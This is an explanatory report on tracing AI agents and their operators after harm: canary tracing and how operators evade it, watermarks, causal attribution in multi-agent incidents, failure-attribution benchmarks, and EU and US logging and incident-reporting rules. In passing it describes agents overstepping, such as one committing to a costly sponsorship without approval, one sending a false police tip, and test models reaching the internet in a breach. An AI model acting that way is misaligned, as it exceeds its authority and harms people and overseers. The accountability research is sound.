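Some agents, such as an intruder moving through a company's servers, do not answer messages. The investigator then has to guess which file the agent will open next, put the canary there and record when something opens it. If the guess is wrong, the canary produces no evidence.

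An investigator may not need to plant a canary. Chocron and colleagues count any sufficiently long passage that the agent read as a usable signal if no other session in the window contains it. Scott Shambaugh's public comment rejecting the code from MJ Rathbun might have qualified. An investigator would have had to ask several providers, because the operator had switched between them, and rule out other agents that had read the same page. A canary shows only that a session read certain material, not that it sent the abusive message. This hardly matters in a private exchange, but on a public web page it could lead the investigator to the wrong account.

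Tracing also depends on victims noticing the harm in time. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 went undetected for 72 days. After that long, the agent may no longer be running, which makes it too late to send it a canary, and the provider may have deleted the log.

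### How well canaries work

The invented order number is a lexical canary, an exact string of characters. Lexical canaries worked almost perfectly in tests where the operator was not trying to evade them. Chocron and colleagues recovered every reference code they had put into conversations and every random identifier they had put into a web server's responses. On ordinary web pages, the main risk was that the agent's software would strip out or summarise the text before the model saw it. Even when another language model extracted the content, the best-placed visible strings survived more than 60 per cent of the time.

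The search takes little computation. In tests on 2,000 to 13,000 sessions, search time grew in proportion to the number of sessions. Searching the text in the form providers already store was about twice as fast as searching character by character. A large provider would have many more sessions to search, but it can divide the work among machines, and the time window excludes most of the log.

A semantic canary is a feature of the content's meaning or style, such as a caller's mood, the topic of a conversation or the purpose of a web page. It can survive summarising and transcription, which often destroy an exact string. The drawback is that many sessions share any one feature, since plenty of callers are angry. Chocron and colleagues therefore draw a secret random set of features, *K*, from a longer list and put all of them into the material. The provider uses a classifier to detect the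 set of features present in each session, *P*, and reports a match if at least *m* of the secret features are there:

|*P* ∩ *K*| ≥ *m*

With a list of 30 features, there are 142,506 possible sets of five. Chocron and colleagues tested sets of that size in three settings:

| Setting | Unmarked material used to measure false matches | Features required | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
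|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | About 180,000 artificial conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | About 200,000 real pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 150 attempts by an AI agent | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

The detection rates are high, but false matches are a serious problem when a provider is busy. If 10,000 conversations were active in the window and only one was the right one, a false-match rate of 1.5 per cent would produce about 150 innocent candidates, and the rate for web pages would produce about 1,060. Chocron and colleagues cut false matches in conversations to 0.2 per cent, or about 20 in this example, by requiring six features out of nine, but this stricter test found only 79 per cent of the marked conversations.

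A semantic match yields a list of suspects, which Chocron and colleagues rank for people to review. An investigator could shorten the list by repeating the match with new features and keeping only the accounts that match both times. Suspending an account after a single match would often punish the wrong operator.

The test conditions may also have made the method look more accurate than it is. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more data to work with, and Chocron and colleagues did not correct for this. The conversations were artificial, and the false-match rate for hacking is based on only 150 unmarked sessions. Semantic searches are also more work for the provider, which has to run a classifier over every active session and briefly keep the data it uses.

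Operators who want to hide can interfere with what reaches the model. This easily defeats lexical canaries, so only semantic ones are useful against a hostile operator. Crude attempts at evasion left most semantic matches intact. A better-informed operator eliminated most of the matches in conversations, but nearly all of them survived on web pages. Evasion also meant that the agents lost information they needed or had to ignore a large share of harmless material. But Chocron and colleagues mostly measured these drawbacks and the loss of matches at different settings, so it is unclear how much a determined operator would have to give up to escape.

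Even a correct match identifies only an account. If the operator used a stolen API key, the account belongs to another victim. If the operator signed up under a false name, investigators still have to trace the account's payments or internet addresses.

### Traces in code and infrastructure

Agents leave many of the same traces as human intruders, including internet addresses, login records, files on rented computers and payments to hosting companies. How far investigators can follow a trace depends on who keeps the matching record. An internet address may identify a machine, and the company that rents out the machine can identify its customer. In the Hugging Face case, that customer had nothing to do with the attack. A bank or card company may be able to supply a person's name, but usually only to the police or a court.

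Code can contain clues too, such as the name of an internal server, a reused password or a line naming the tool that wrote it. The style of the code may suggest that a model wrote it, but that isn't enough to identify the operator.

If an agent is still answering messages, investigators can try model fingerprinting, which means asking it chosen questions and comparing its answers with those of known models. Chocron and colleagues point out that a fingerprint identifies a model but not the account using it, and a popular model has many customers.

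Any of these clues may be faked. Chan and colleagues note that an attacker can copy the name a program declares when it connects to a service. An operator can tell an agent to write in another company's style, leave another group's tools behind or claim to work for a rival, much as a state may try to pass off its attack as another state's.

Records outside the agent's control are harder to fake. The TechRadar article, by the co-founder of the security company Mitiga, advises organisations to rely on logs from their own login services, cloud accounts and code repositories, and to treat what an agent says about itself only as a claim. The advice is sound, though Mitiga has an interest in the subject. But even an accurate log points to the wrong person if the login was stolen. Investigators can be more confident when several traces from separate sources agree, as they did in the Hugging Face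 case, because an imitator would have to fake them all.

### Watermarks and signed provenance data

Some developers watermark their models' output. In text, a watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. In the most common design, the software divides the model's vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list before each word and makes the model more likely to choose green words. Readers don't notice the pattern, but a detector that can reconstruct the lists can count the green words.

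Suppose half the vocabulary is green each time. A 200-word text written without the watermark would contain about 100 green words, give or take seven. A count of 140 would occur by chance less than once in ten million such texts. In a 30-word text message, the same share would be 21 green words, which happens by chance about once in fifty messages. The broadband agent's texts would probably be too short for a reliable answer.

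A watermark of this kind can show at best which model produced a text. Chocron and colleagues add that paraphrasing destroys it. They also argue that it is poorly suited to tracing an operator, because it marks the model's output, while only the provider's records link that output to an account. An ordinary watermark carries no information about a particular agent, though a developer could in principle include an agent ID in one, as Chan and colleagues suggest.

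Signed provenance data is a digitally signed statement about a file's origin, attached to the file. The best-known standard is C2PA. The signature identifies whoever signed the statement, which might be a camera maker, a software company or a model provider. If the statement includes an agent ID, it can also lead to an operator. Taking a screenshot of an image or copying the text out of a document leaves the statement behind, so a missing statement is not evidence that a person made the content.

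Both kinds of mark apply only to content. An agent that deletes a database or copies a password file may leave no text or image to examine.

### When the operator runs the model itself

Canary tracing is impossible when an operator runs an open-weight model on its own machines, because no provider has a log to search. The operator also controls how the model generates text, so it can leave out a watermark that depends on the generating software. Chocron and colleagues exclude self-hosted models from their method.

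The limit comes from where the model runs, and open weights alone do not create it. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company such as OpenRouter or Fireworks AI, and those companies can search for a canary as easily as the developer of a closed model. An operator who rents a computer and installs the model on it falls in between. The company that owns the computer has no log of the model's inputs, but it has a customer it could identify. Some researchers have proposed that such companies should verify who their customers are, as banks do.

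Chocron and colleagues argue that hosted models still cover the most important cases, because even malicious operators want the most capable models and the least trouble. They cite the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 and a lone attacker who used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. These cases show that some serious attackers use hosted models, but they are poor evidence of how many do, because attackers who use them are much more likely to be found out.

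An unsuccessful search does not prove that the operator ran the model itself, because the canary may never have reached the model or the right provider may not have taken part. In July, Hugging Face might have learned within hours that it was dealing with a hosted model if OpenAI had run a search that included its internal test runs. Hugging Face would have learned very little if that search had found nothing.

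Credentials can still work for self-hosted agents if their operators choose to register. South and colleagues designed their tokens for agents on any machine, and the Chinese system assumes that agents run on their owners' computers or cloud accounts. If the operator of a self-hosted agent is hiding, investigators have only forensic traces and whatever the operator reveals by mistake.

### The methods compared

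| Method | What it identifies | Whose cooperation it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent ID | One instance of an agent, and its operator if the issuer knows who that is | The operator, the issuer and services that ask for IDs | Agents without an ID; stolen or copied IDs |
| Authenticated delegation | The account holder who authorised the agent, and what they allowed | The operator, the identity service and the website | False names at login; stolen tokens; agents posing as people |
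| Signed web requests | Whoever holds the signing key, often a company | The key holder and the website | Unsigned requests; customers acting through the company |
| Split-knowledge binding | A verified person or organisation | The operator, the website, both agencies and a legal authority | Straw principals; unregistered agents; agents sharing a key |
| Lexical canary | A session and an account | The model provider, and someone who can put text in front of the agent | Altered text; deliberate evasion; self-hosted models |
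| Semantic canary | A list of possible sessions and accounts | The same as for a lexical canary | False matches; well-informed evasion; self-hosted models |
| Forensic traces | A machine, a hosting account or a company, and sometimes a person | Hosting companies, platforms and banks, often under court order | Hijacked machines; stolen credentials; deliberate imitation |
| Model fingerprint | A model | None from the operator, but the agent must answer questions | Models with many customers; agents that have stopped responding |
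| Watermark | A model | The developer or provider that adds the mark, and whoever runs the detector | Short or paraphrased text; self-hosted models; acts that leave no content |
| Signed provenance data | Whoever signed the statement | The signer, and everyone who passes the file on | Screenshots and copied text; stolen signing keys |

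## When several agents were involved, how is the harmful act found?

Identifying every agent that took part in an event does not settle whose act did the damage.

Suppose the agency in the broadband case had hired two messaging companies, each with its own agent. The agency's agent, A, wrongly tells the other two, B and C, that the former customer is a bad debtor and instructs them to inform her employer. Both write to him. Either message alone would have lost her the promotion, and neither B nor C would have written without A's instruction. So the harm occurs if A passes on the wrong instruction and either B or C carries it out.

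### Removing one act at a time

Lawyers usually start with the but-for test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. A is a cause because nobody would have written to the employer without its instruction. But if either B or C had sent nothing, the employer would still have received the other's message. Neither is therefore a cause under the test, although each sent a false accusation that was enough to do the damage, and B's operator escapes responsibility only because another company's agent did the same thing.

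The legal test that Porter and colleagues suggest gives a better answer. A's instruction and B's message were together enough to cause the harm, but A's instruction alone was not. B was therefore a necessary part of a sufficient set of conditions, and so was C.

### Actual causation

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a more general definition of actual causation, meaning the causes of one particular event. An investigator writes the event down as a small model that lists who did what and gives rules for how each act depends on the others. Halpern's later version loosens the but-for test by letting the investigator change several acts at once and hold other facts as they really were. The acts together are a cause if changing them all makes the harm disappear and changing only some of them would not have been enough.

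In the example, A's instruction is a cause by itself. Removing only B's or only C's message would not prevent the harm, but removing both would, so the two messages together are also a cause, and each is part of that cause.

Holding facts fixed matters when one agent is a backup for another. Suppose B writes, and C stays silent but would have written if B had not. Under the but-for test, B is again not a cause, because C would have written instead. Under Halpern's definition, the investigator can hold C's actual silence fixed and consider what would have happened without B's message. The employer would have heard nothing, so B is a cause.

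Hana Chockler and Halpern turned this into a degree of responsibility, which *AUDITA* writes as

ρ = 1 / (|*X*| + |*W*|)

where *X* is the set of acts the investigator changes and *W* is the set of facts held fixed. A scores 1. B and C score 1/2 each, because preventing the harm without touching A's instruction means changing two acts. These are grades and not shares, so they need not add up to one.

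### Shapley shares

People who want shares often use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result. It adds the agents one at a time, in every possible order, and credits the harm to the agent whose arrival makes it happen. Three agents have six orderings:

| Order of arrival | Agent that completes the harm |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
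| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A completes the harm in four of the six, so its share is 2/3. B and C get 1/6 each.

This kind of causal share does not measure blame, because it is calculated only from the list of combinations that would have been enough for the harm. A gets 2/3 whether it made up the debt or accurately repeated what a data broker had told it. B gets 1/6 whether or not its operator had promised to check such claims. The shares also depend on how many other agents joined in. If a fourth agent had sent the same message, A's share would rise to 3/4 and B's would fall to 1/12, though neither had done anything different. Courts divide liability on other grounds as well, including fault.

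### Rerunning the episode

In the example, the rules linking the acts to the harm are known in advance, but in a real incident an investigator has to find out what would have happened if the agents had acted differently. Counterfactual replay does this by experiment. The investigator restores the agents and their surroundings to the moment before a step, changes that step, lets everything run from there, and compares the result with a rerun in which nothing changed. Changing only one step at a time has the same weakness as the but-for test, so the investigator also has to try combinations, such as removing B's and C's messages together.

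*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites an experiment called ChainSWE, which used an intervention to measure how much earlier repairs contributed to later failures. Coding agents repaired a series of bugs in the same code. They fixed 58.9 per cent of the bugs when each repair started from a correct copy, but only 36.5 per cent when it started from the code left by earlier repairs. Inherited damage accounted for 48 per cent of the later failures.

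Random outputs make replay harder. A language model usually picks its words partly by chance, so a rerun can turn out differently even if nobody has changed anything. If the harm disappears in one rerun without A's instruction, that may be luck. Investigators can address this by running the scenario many times with and without the instruction. If the harm followed in 90 of 100 reruns with the instruction and 5 of 100 without it, the instruction raised the risk by about 85 percentage points.

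Turning off the randomness is also difficult. A server that handles several requests together may add numbers in a different order, and the resulting rounding differences can change a model's answer. *AUDITA* therefore gets exact reruns only with a fixed copy of the model, on an otherwise idle server, one rerun at a time. An investigator who depends on a hosted model cannot normally arrange this and has to rely on statistics instead.

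Restoring the starting point can also go wrong without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a test environment at 24 points and compared the restored copies with the original run. A fixed script chose every action, without a language model, and the only randomness came from simulated tool failures. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they departed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when the failure rate was 5 per cent, and at 20 of the 24 when it was 20 per cent. An investigator who compared the copies only with each other would have wrongly trusted them. The saved copies had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tools failed. Once the researchers restored that too, every copy matched the original run. The final task score was the same even when the copies differed from the original, so it is unclear how often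 such a mistake would change a finding about harm.

The investigator also has to choose what to change in the rerun. If B has already written to the employer, deleting the false debt from B's memory leaves the message in the employer's inbox. To measure the full effect of the error, the rerun has to start before the error occurred.

Without an intervention, a pattern in the records can look like a cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined 9,199 successful attacks on AI agents from a safety benchmark and found that 84.9 per cent had arrived through the responses of online services. But the benchmark's designers had used that route in 84.6 per cent of the tasks, so the result does not show that such responses are especially dangerous.

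### Naming the culprit from the log

Replay needs a system that someone can restart, so many researchers instead ask a language model to find the error by reading the log. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard benchmark for this, Who&When. It has 184 logs from 127 systems in which a team of agents failed to answer a question. The task is to name the decisive error and the agent that made it. The decisive error is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The 126 shorter logs have at most about ten steps each, and the other 58 have up to 130.

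Zhang and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o identified the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time when shown the whole log, and the right step 14.2 per cent of the time when shown the log one step at a time. These were the best methods for each task. Random guessing would have been right about 21 per cent of the time for the agent and 12 per cent for the step.

Accuracy rose sharply in 2026. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) map which earlier steps each step took information from, then trace errors through the map. They identified the right agent in 72.3 per cent of all 184 logs and the exact step in 52.7 per cent, which are among the best published results. In 71.7 per cent of logs, they came within three steps of the right one.

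Other studies report short and long logs separately. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) also follows errors from step to step, and looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks whether an agent introduced an error or only passed it on. In one of its logs, a program correctly found that the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart were Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests recent models with only an ordinary prompt.

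| Test | Short logs: agent | Short logs: exact step | Long logs: agent | Long logs: exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, best score in each column without the correct answer | 51.1% | 16.6% | 53.4% | 8.8% |
| Liao and colleagues | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | 66.7% | 54.0% | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

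The table does not show which method is best, because the studies used different models. Liao and colleagues relied on GPT-4o, which is much older than Opus 5. Judging by their percentages, Zheng and colleagues also tested only about 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so a single long log shifts the score on long logs by almost four percentage points.

A model's internal activity may contain information that its answers leave out. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a small model, Qwen 7B, while it read the short logs. The classifier found the right step 47.6 per cent of the time, against 14.3 per cent for the best of the model's own answers. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses internal activity in a similar way and reports beating the strongest comparison method by 5.65 points on the short logs and 9.19 on the long ones. Investigators can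 use this approach only with a model whose internals they can access.

Planted errors are much easier to find than natural ones. A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, contains 12,326 failures, each made by inserting one error into a run. Guo and colleagues located 80.9 per cent of the errors planted in runs of a system called Magentic-One, but only 31.0 per cent of the errors the system had made by itself. They also found that in 636 of 811 runs with planted errors, a leftover record revealed the planted step. They deleted this record before testing, but a method that read the original logs could have scored well without diagnosing the error.

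The answers in Who&When are uncertain. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their first answers. They settled these by discussion, without rerunning anything, so accuracy on this dataset means agreement with their judgment. Labels from replay have a different problem when the failure is something an agent didn't do. In the tests behind *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), such a failure is placed where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end. A rule that always blames the last step can therefore beat other methods partly because of how these failures are labelled.

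The benchmark also allows only one cause per failure. In the employer example, the correct answer would be A's instruction, with no mention of B or C. A tool that finds the exact step about half the time can help a developer decide where to look first, but it is far too unreliable to justify blaming a company.

### AUDITA: several causes and a checked record

*AUDITA* is designed for cases with more than one culprit or none. Recording starts before anything goes wrong. Each agent signs every message it sends to another agent, lists the earlier messages it was acting on, and states what the message is meant to achieve. The messages go into a log built so that nobody can alter or delete an entry unnoticed.

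After an incident, someone defines the harm as a condition that software can check, such as a false claim of debt reaching an employer. The system collects the messages that led to it and drops any whose effect never arrived. If B's message had bounced, the system would drop B. The system then grades the remaining agents with Chockler and Halpern's formula. It also treats a failure to act as a possible cause, so an agent that should have stopped the messages but stayed silent gets a grade.

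Separately, the system compares each agent's conduct with duties its operators registered in advance. It finds an agent culpable only if the agent both breached a duty and helped cause the harm. Suppose B and C had a duty to check debts against the agency's billing records and neither did. Both would be culpable, with a grade of 1/2 each. If A had accurately repeated a broker's claim and had no duty to check it, A would keep its grade of 1 but not be culpable.

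The system reports a cause only if a rerun without it lowers the risk of harm by a set margin. If part of the log is missing, the system gives a range of grades instead of a single grade. *AUDITA* also proves that an agent whose recorded conduct complied with its duties can never be found culpable, as long as nobody has stolen its signing key. This holds even if a rogue agent does harm only when an innocent agent has sent it a message, which makes the innocent agent a but-for cause. In 600 simulated incidents, such attacks always raised the innocent agent's causal grade to 1, but the system never found it culpable.

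A check based on duties will clear an agent that follows every rule but causes harm through an honest mistake. The findings also depend heavily on which duties somebody chose to register. With the causal facts unchanged, applying a different standard changed who was culpable in 69.8 per cent of cases.

The main test used a team of agents solving school maths problems, some with deliberately added faults. The error is the sum of the differences between the reported grades and the correct ones. It was 0.589 for a language model reading the log, 0.223 for Shapley shares and 0.159 for AUDITA, which did not see the correct answers. Between 95 and 98 per cent of the failures had two causes: a solver that made a mistake, and the agent that combined the solvers' answers, which would have prevented the failure if it had done its duty.

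On simulated factory accidents based on 42 public accident reports, AUDITA recovered the grades exactly. It also blamed nobody in 300 accidents that had no culprit. Language models given the same incidents always named someone, even though the prompt offered "none" as an answer.

The correct grades in these tests follow the same theory of responsibility that AUDITA applies, so the results show that the software carries out the theory properly, but not that a court would accept it. The tests also gave AUDITA a system it could rerun. On the static logs of Who&When, which don't allow this, it named the right agent in 40.8 per cent of cases, slightly below the weakest of three ordinary ways of asking the same language model. Analysis time doubles with each additional candidate cause, and about eight candidates take one second. When the researchers moved 31 per cent of the coordination outside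 the log, AUDITA missed part of the responsibility but did not assign it to anyone else.

### Provenance, and harms without a single bad step

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* that developers and operators have to build explicit provenance into a system from the start, meaning a running record of how each component and each party contributed to an outcome. They consider this necessary because components that each pass a safety review can still break the rules in combination. The record must make contributions measurable, tie them to verified events and to what each party knew, and be available early enough for someone to intervene.

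They measure the contribution of a party *p* to a harm ω in a run τ as

κ(*p*, ω, τ) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ]

For each party, κ is the risk of harm in the run as it happened, minus the risk with that party's decisions taken out. The party's responsibility is proportional to κ if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero if it could not. Any remaining responsibility falls to institutions, such as those that set standards or monitor incidents. Because the test is what a reasonably informed party would have foreseen, a company gains nothing by staying ignorant.

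The formula has the same flaw as the but-for test. In the employer example, κ is 1 for A and 0 for both B and C, so the companies behind B and C would bear no responsibility no matter how foreseeable the harm was. The argument for keeping records does not depend on this formula, and an investigator could apply Halpern's definition to the same records.

Hu and colleagues also tested monitors that watch a run in progress and estimate whether it will fail. On four sets of agent tasks, the trained monitors did much better than chance. In web tasks, for instance, one monitor estimated a failure risk of 0.51 when the agent made a badly aimed search, typically a quarter of the way through the run. Hu and colleagues attribute the badly aimed search to the search tool's developer, for not specifying the tool's limits. But the monitor only predicts failure, and nobody reran the task with a better tool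 to see whether it would have succeeded.

Some object that such records are expensive and favour large companies. Hu and colleagues reply that lack of trust holds back the use of agents more than the cost of records does. They support this mainly with business surveys and a comparison with self-driving cars, which is thin evidence. Others object that the parties will never agree on how to weigh different kinds of responsibility. Hu and colleagues accept this, and want the weights written down so that people can see what they are arguing about.

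OpenAI and Anthropic worked out what their own agents had done in 2026 from ordinary transcripts, so the claim that explicit provenance is the only workable basis for responsibility goes too far. It is more convincing when agents from several companies interact and no company holds the whole record.

It is also more convincing for harms that build up over many interactions, which AUDITA excludes because it needs an event at a particular time. Suppose the agency's agents spend a year nudging thousands of customers to keep contracts they do not need. No single text is serious enough to count as the harmful act, and removing any one would change almost nothing. Hu and colleagues give two similar examples, an assistant that gradually narrows its users' choices and small biases that add up across a population. They argue that investigators of such harms should ask how people's beliefs and choices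 would have differed without the system's continuing influence. To find out, an investigator would have to compare many customers over time, including some whom the agents never contacted. Hu and colleagues propose monitoring on that scale but have not tried it, and their experiments cover only individual tasks.

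## What must be logged, and can the logs be trusted as evidence?

Every way of finding a harmful act, from rerunning an episode to comparing customers over a year, needs records made before there was anything to investigate. The people who design a log therefore have to guess what an investigator will want to know.

### What a log needs to contain

Nine kinds of entry cover most of what an investigator would ask in the broadband case:

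| Entry | Question it answers | In the broadband case |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When did each step happen, and in what order? | Did the false debt appear before or after the agent heard from the data broker? |
| Instance | Which running copy acted? | Which of the thirty copies wrote to the employer? |
| Account | Whose account called the model? | The agency's, or someone else's using a stolen key? |
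| Instruction | What did the operator ask for? | "Reduce cancellations", with or without limits |
| Input | What had the agent read? | Did any document mention a debt? |
| Output | What did the model produce? | The wording of the accusation |
| Tool call | What did the agent do with the output? | Did it send the message or discard it? |
| Authorisation | Who allowed this step, and within what limits? | Could the agent contact people other than customers? |
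| Model version | Which model produced the output? | Can investigators rerun the episode on the same model? |

The model provider and the operator usually log different things, but an investigator could match their entries if both logs used the same reference number for each model call. The operator's software would store that number next to the action that followed the call.

Logs need to record what a user asked for separately from what the user approved. In a case discussed in *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. The instruction alone doesn't settle whether the agent overstepped, since a sponsorship is one way of getting into the forum. A record of approvals would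 show whether he had been asked to approve the payment first. Yao wants courts to use such logs as the main evidence in liability cases, to find the step at which an agent departed from its task. He also considers keeping them part of a developer's duty of care.

Even a record of approval can mislead. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs miss failures in how people and AI systems work together, such as confusion over who was supposed to check what. If an employee at the agency clicked "approve" on two hundred messages in a minute, the log would show two hundred approvals but not whether she had read any of the messages.

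### The EU's duty to keep logs

The EU AI Act defines a "provider" as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The provider need not be the company that supplied the underlying model. A "deployer" is the organisation using the system, and "operator" covers both, as well as importers and distributors. If the broadband agency had built its agent on another company's model, the agency would be both provider and deployer under the Act.

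The logging duties cover only high-risk systems, a category that includes AI used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, or to monitor the system in use. Article 12 lists specific entries only for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a police database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

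Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 21 lets a public authority ask a provider for access to the logs, but gives victims no such right.

The log that links a model call to an account could easily fall outside these rules, because a company that only hosts the model is not necessarily the AI Act provider of the high-risk system built on it. Article 25 requires the host and that provider to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, but it does not require the host to keep that log.

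None of these logging duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national oversight bodies were late. For stand-alone high-risk systems, the start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk systems in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the start is now 2 August 2028.

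Many systems will remain outside the duties even then:

- **Systems that are not high-risk.** The agency's customer-retention agent probably belongs here, as does a coding agent like the one that attacked Scott Shambaugh.
- **Older systems.** A high-risk system already in use before the start date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
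- **Military and national security systems,** if that is their only purpose.
- **Research and testing.** The Act excludes systems built solely for scientific research, and any testing or development before a system reaches the market or enters service. It does not exclude testing in real-world conditions.

A system used only internally can still be subject to logging requirements, because putting a system into service includes a company's own use. A bank that builds a credit-scoring system for its own staff will have to keep logs, but a developer testing an unreleased model in its own laboratory generally will not. Whether the developer must keep logs is less clear if the model gets out of the laboratory and its actions have real-world effects that the developer never planned to test.

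### Duties to report incidents

A duty to keep logs produces evidence whether or not anyone has noticed a problem, while a duty to report begins only once someone has. The report is also written by an organisation that may be at fault, and nobody can check it if the underlying logs are gone.

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Such incidents include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the authorities.

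The European Commission's *Article 73* also requires the AI Act provider, which has to investigate, to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Without this rule, a company could repair the system and nobody could then rerun the episode.

The reporting duty in Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the amendments to the Act postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so the duty probably has little practical effect until December 2027.

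Article 55 of the AI Act already requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. In its draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission (2025) treats this duty as separate from the one in Article 73. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the Article 55 duty may not cover the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never placed it on the market. OpenAI might still have to report, since a smaller share of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it has released.

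California and New York regulate the developers of the most advanced AI models, known as frontier models. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes California's SB 53 as the first such law in the United States. Pozza, Scott and White note that New York's RAISE Act gives developers much less time to report than SB 53 does.

| Law | What must be reported | Deadline | Applies from |
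|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026, but the high-risk rules come later |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent public threat | 1 January 2026 |
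| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* gives California's deadlines. California and New York both pay more attention to internal use than the EU does. The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. In New York, an incident report must state whether the incident involved internal use.

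Neither state's incident reports would help much with tracing. The IRMI summary of the RAISE Act lists only three other items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and a short, plain description. An official reading such a report learns that an incident happened but cannot check which agent caused it. SB 53 also exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, so victims may never see them.

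The EU deadlines run from the day a company becomes aware of an incident, which can be hard to determine. OpenAI had several warnings before it connected its agents with Hugging Face. The first came in late May, The Next Web reports, when a team saw models under test reaching the internet. A regulator and the company could reasonably disagree about which warning counted as awareness. Anthropic discovered the January intrusion in August, so a deadline based on awareness would have started running seven months after the intrusion.

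An older rule for cars is narrower and more demanding. Since 2017, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required cars with highly automated driving systems to store the time and position whenever control passes between the driver and the car, the car prompts the driver to take over, or the system develops a fault. The law thus specifies the entries needed to establish whether the person or the system was driving. After an accident, the car's owner must arrange for the data to reach anyone who needs it for a legal claim. An equivalent rule for AI agents would be harder to write, because agents can cause harm in far more ways than cars can, and some of those harms, such as a false message to someone's employer, are much harder to notice than a crash.

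### How a hash chain reveals changes

A log is weak evidence if the organisation under investigation could have edited it. A tamper-evident log lets other people detect edits, though it does not prevent them. These logs usually rely on a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. Changing even one letter produces a different code, and finding another text with the same code is practically impossible.

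In a hash chain, each entry's code depends on the entry and on the code before it. With three entries *e*₁, *e*₂ and *e*₃ and a hash function *H*, the codes are:

*h*₁ = *H*(*e*₁)

*h*₂ = *H*(*h*₁, *e*₂)

*h*₃ = *H*(*h*₂, *e*₃)

Suppose the agency's log contains the three entries below, and someone later changes the recipient in the second from the customer's employer to the customer. The codes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

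| Entry | Original code | Code recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 14:02:07, agent opens the customer's file | 5a1c | 5a1c |
| 2. 14:02:31, agent emails the employer about a debt | 91f7 | c40b |
| 3. 14:02:50, agent closes the file | 2e88 | 7d36 |

If the forger doesn't change the stored codes, an auditor who recalculates them gets c40b for the second entry, where the log has 91f7. If the forger replaces that code, the third entry's code no longer matches, so the forger has to recalculate every code from the altered entry to the end of the log.

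Anyone who controls the whole log can do this in moments. The new chain, ending in 7d36, is consistent, and an auditor who has only the log cannot tell that it is false. The forgery can be detected only if someone else kept the original last code, 2e88. An operator could send the latest code to an outside body every few minutes without revealing what the log contains. Entries added since the last code was sent could still be changed without detection.

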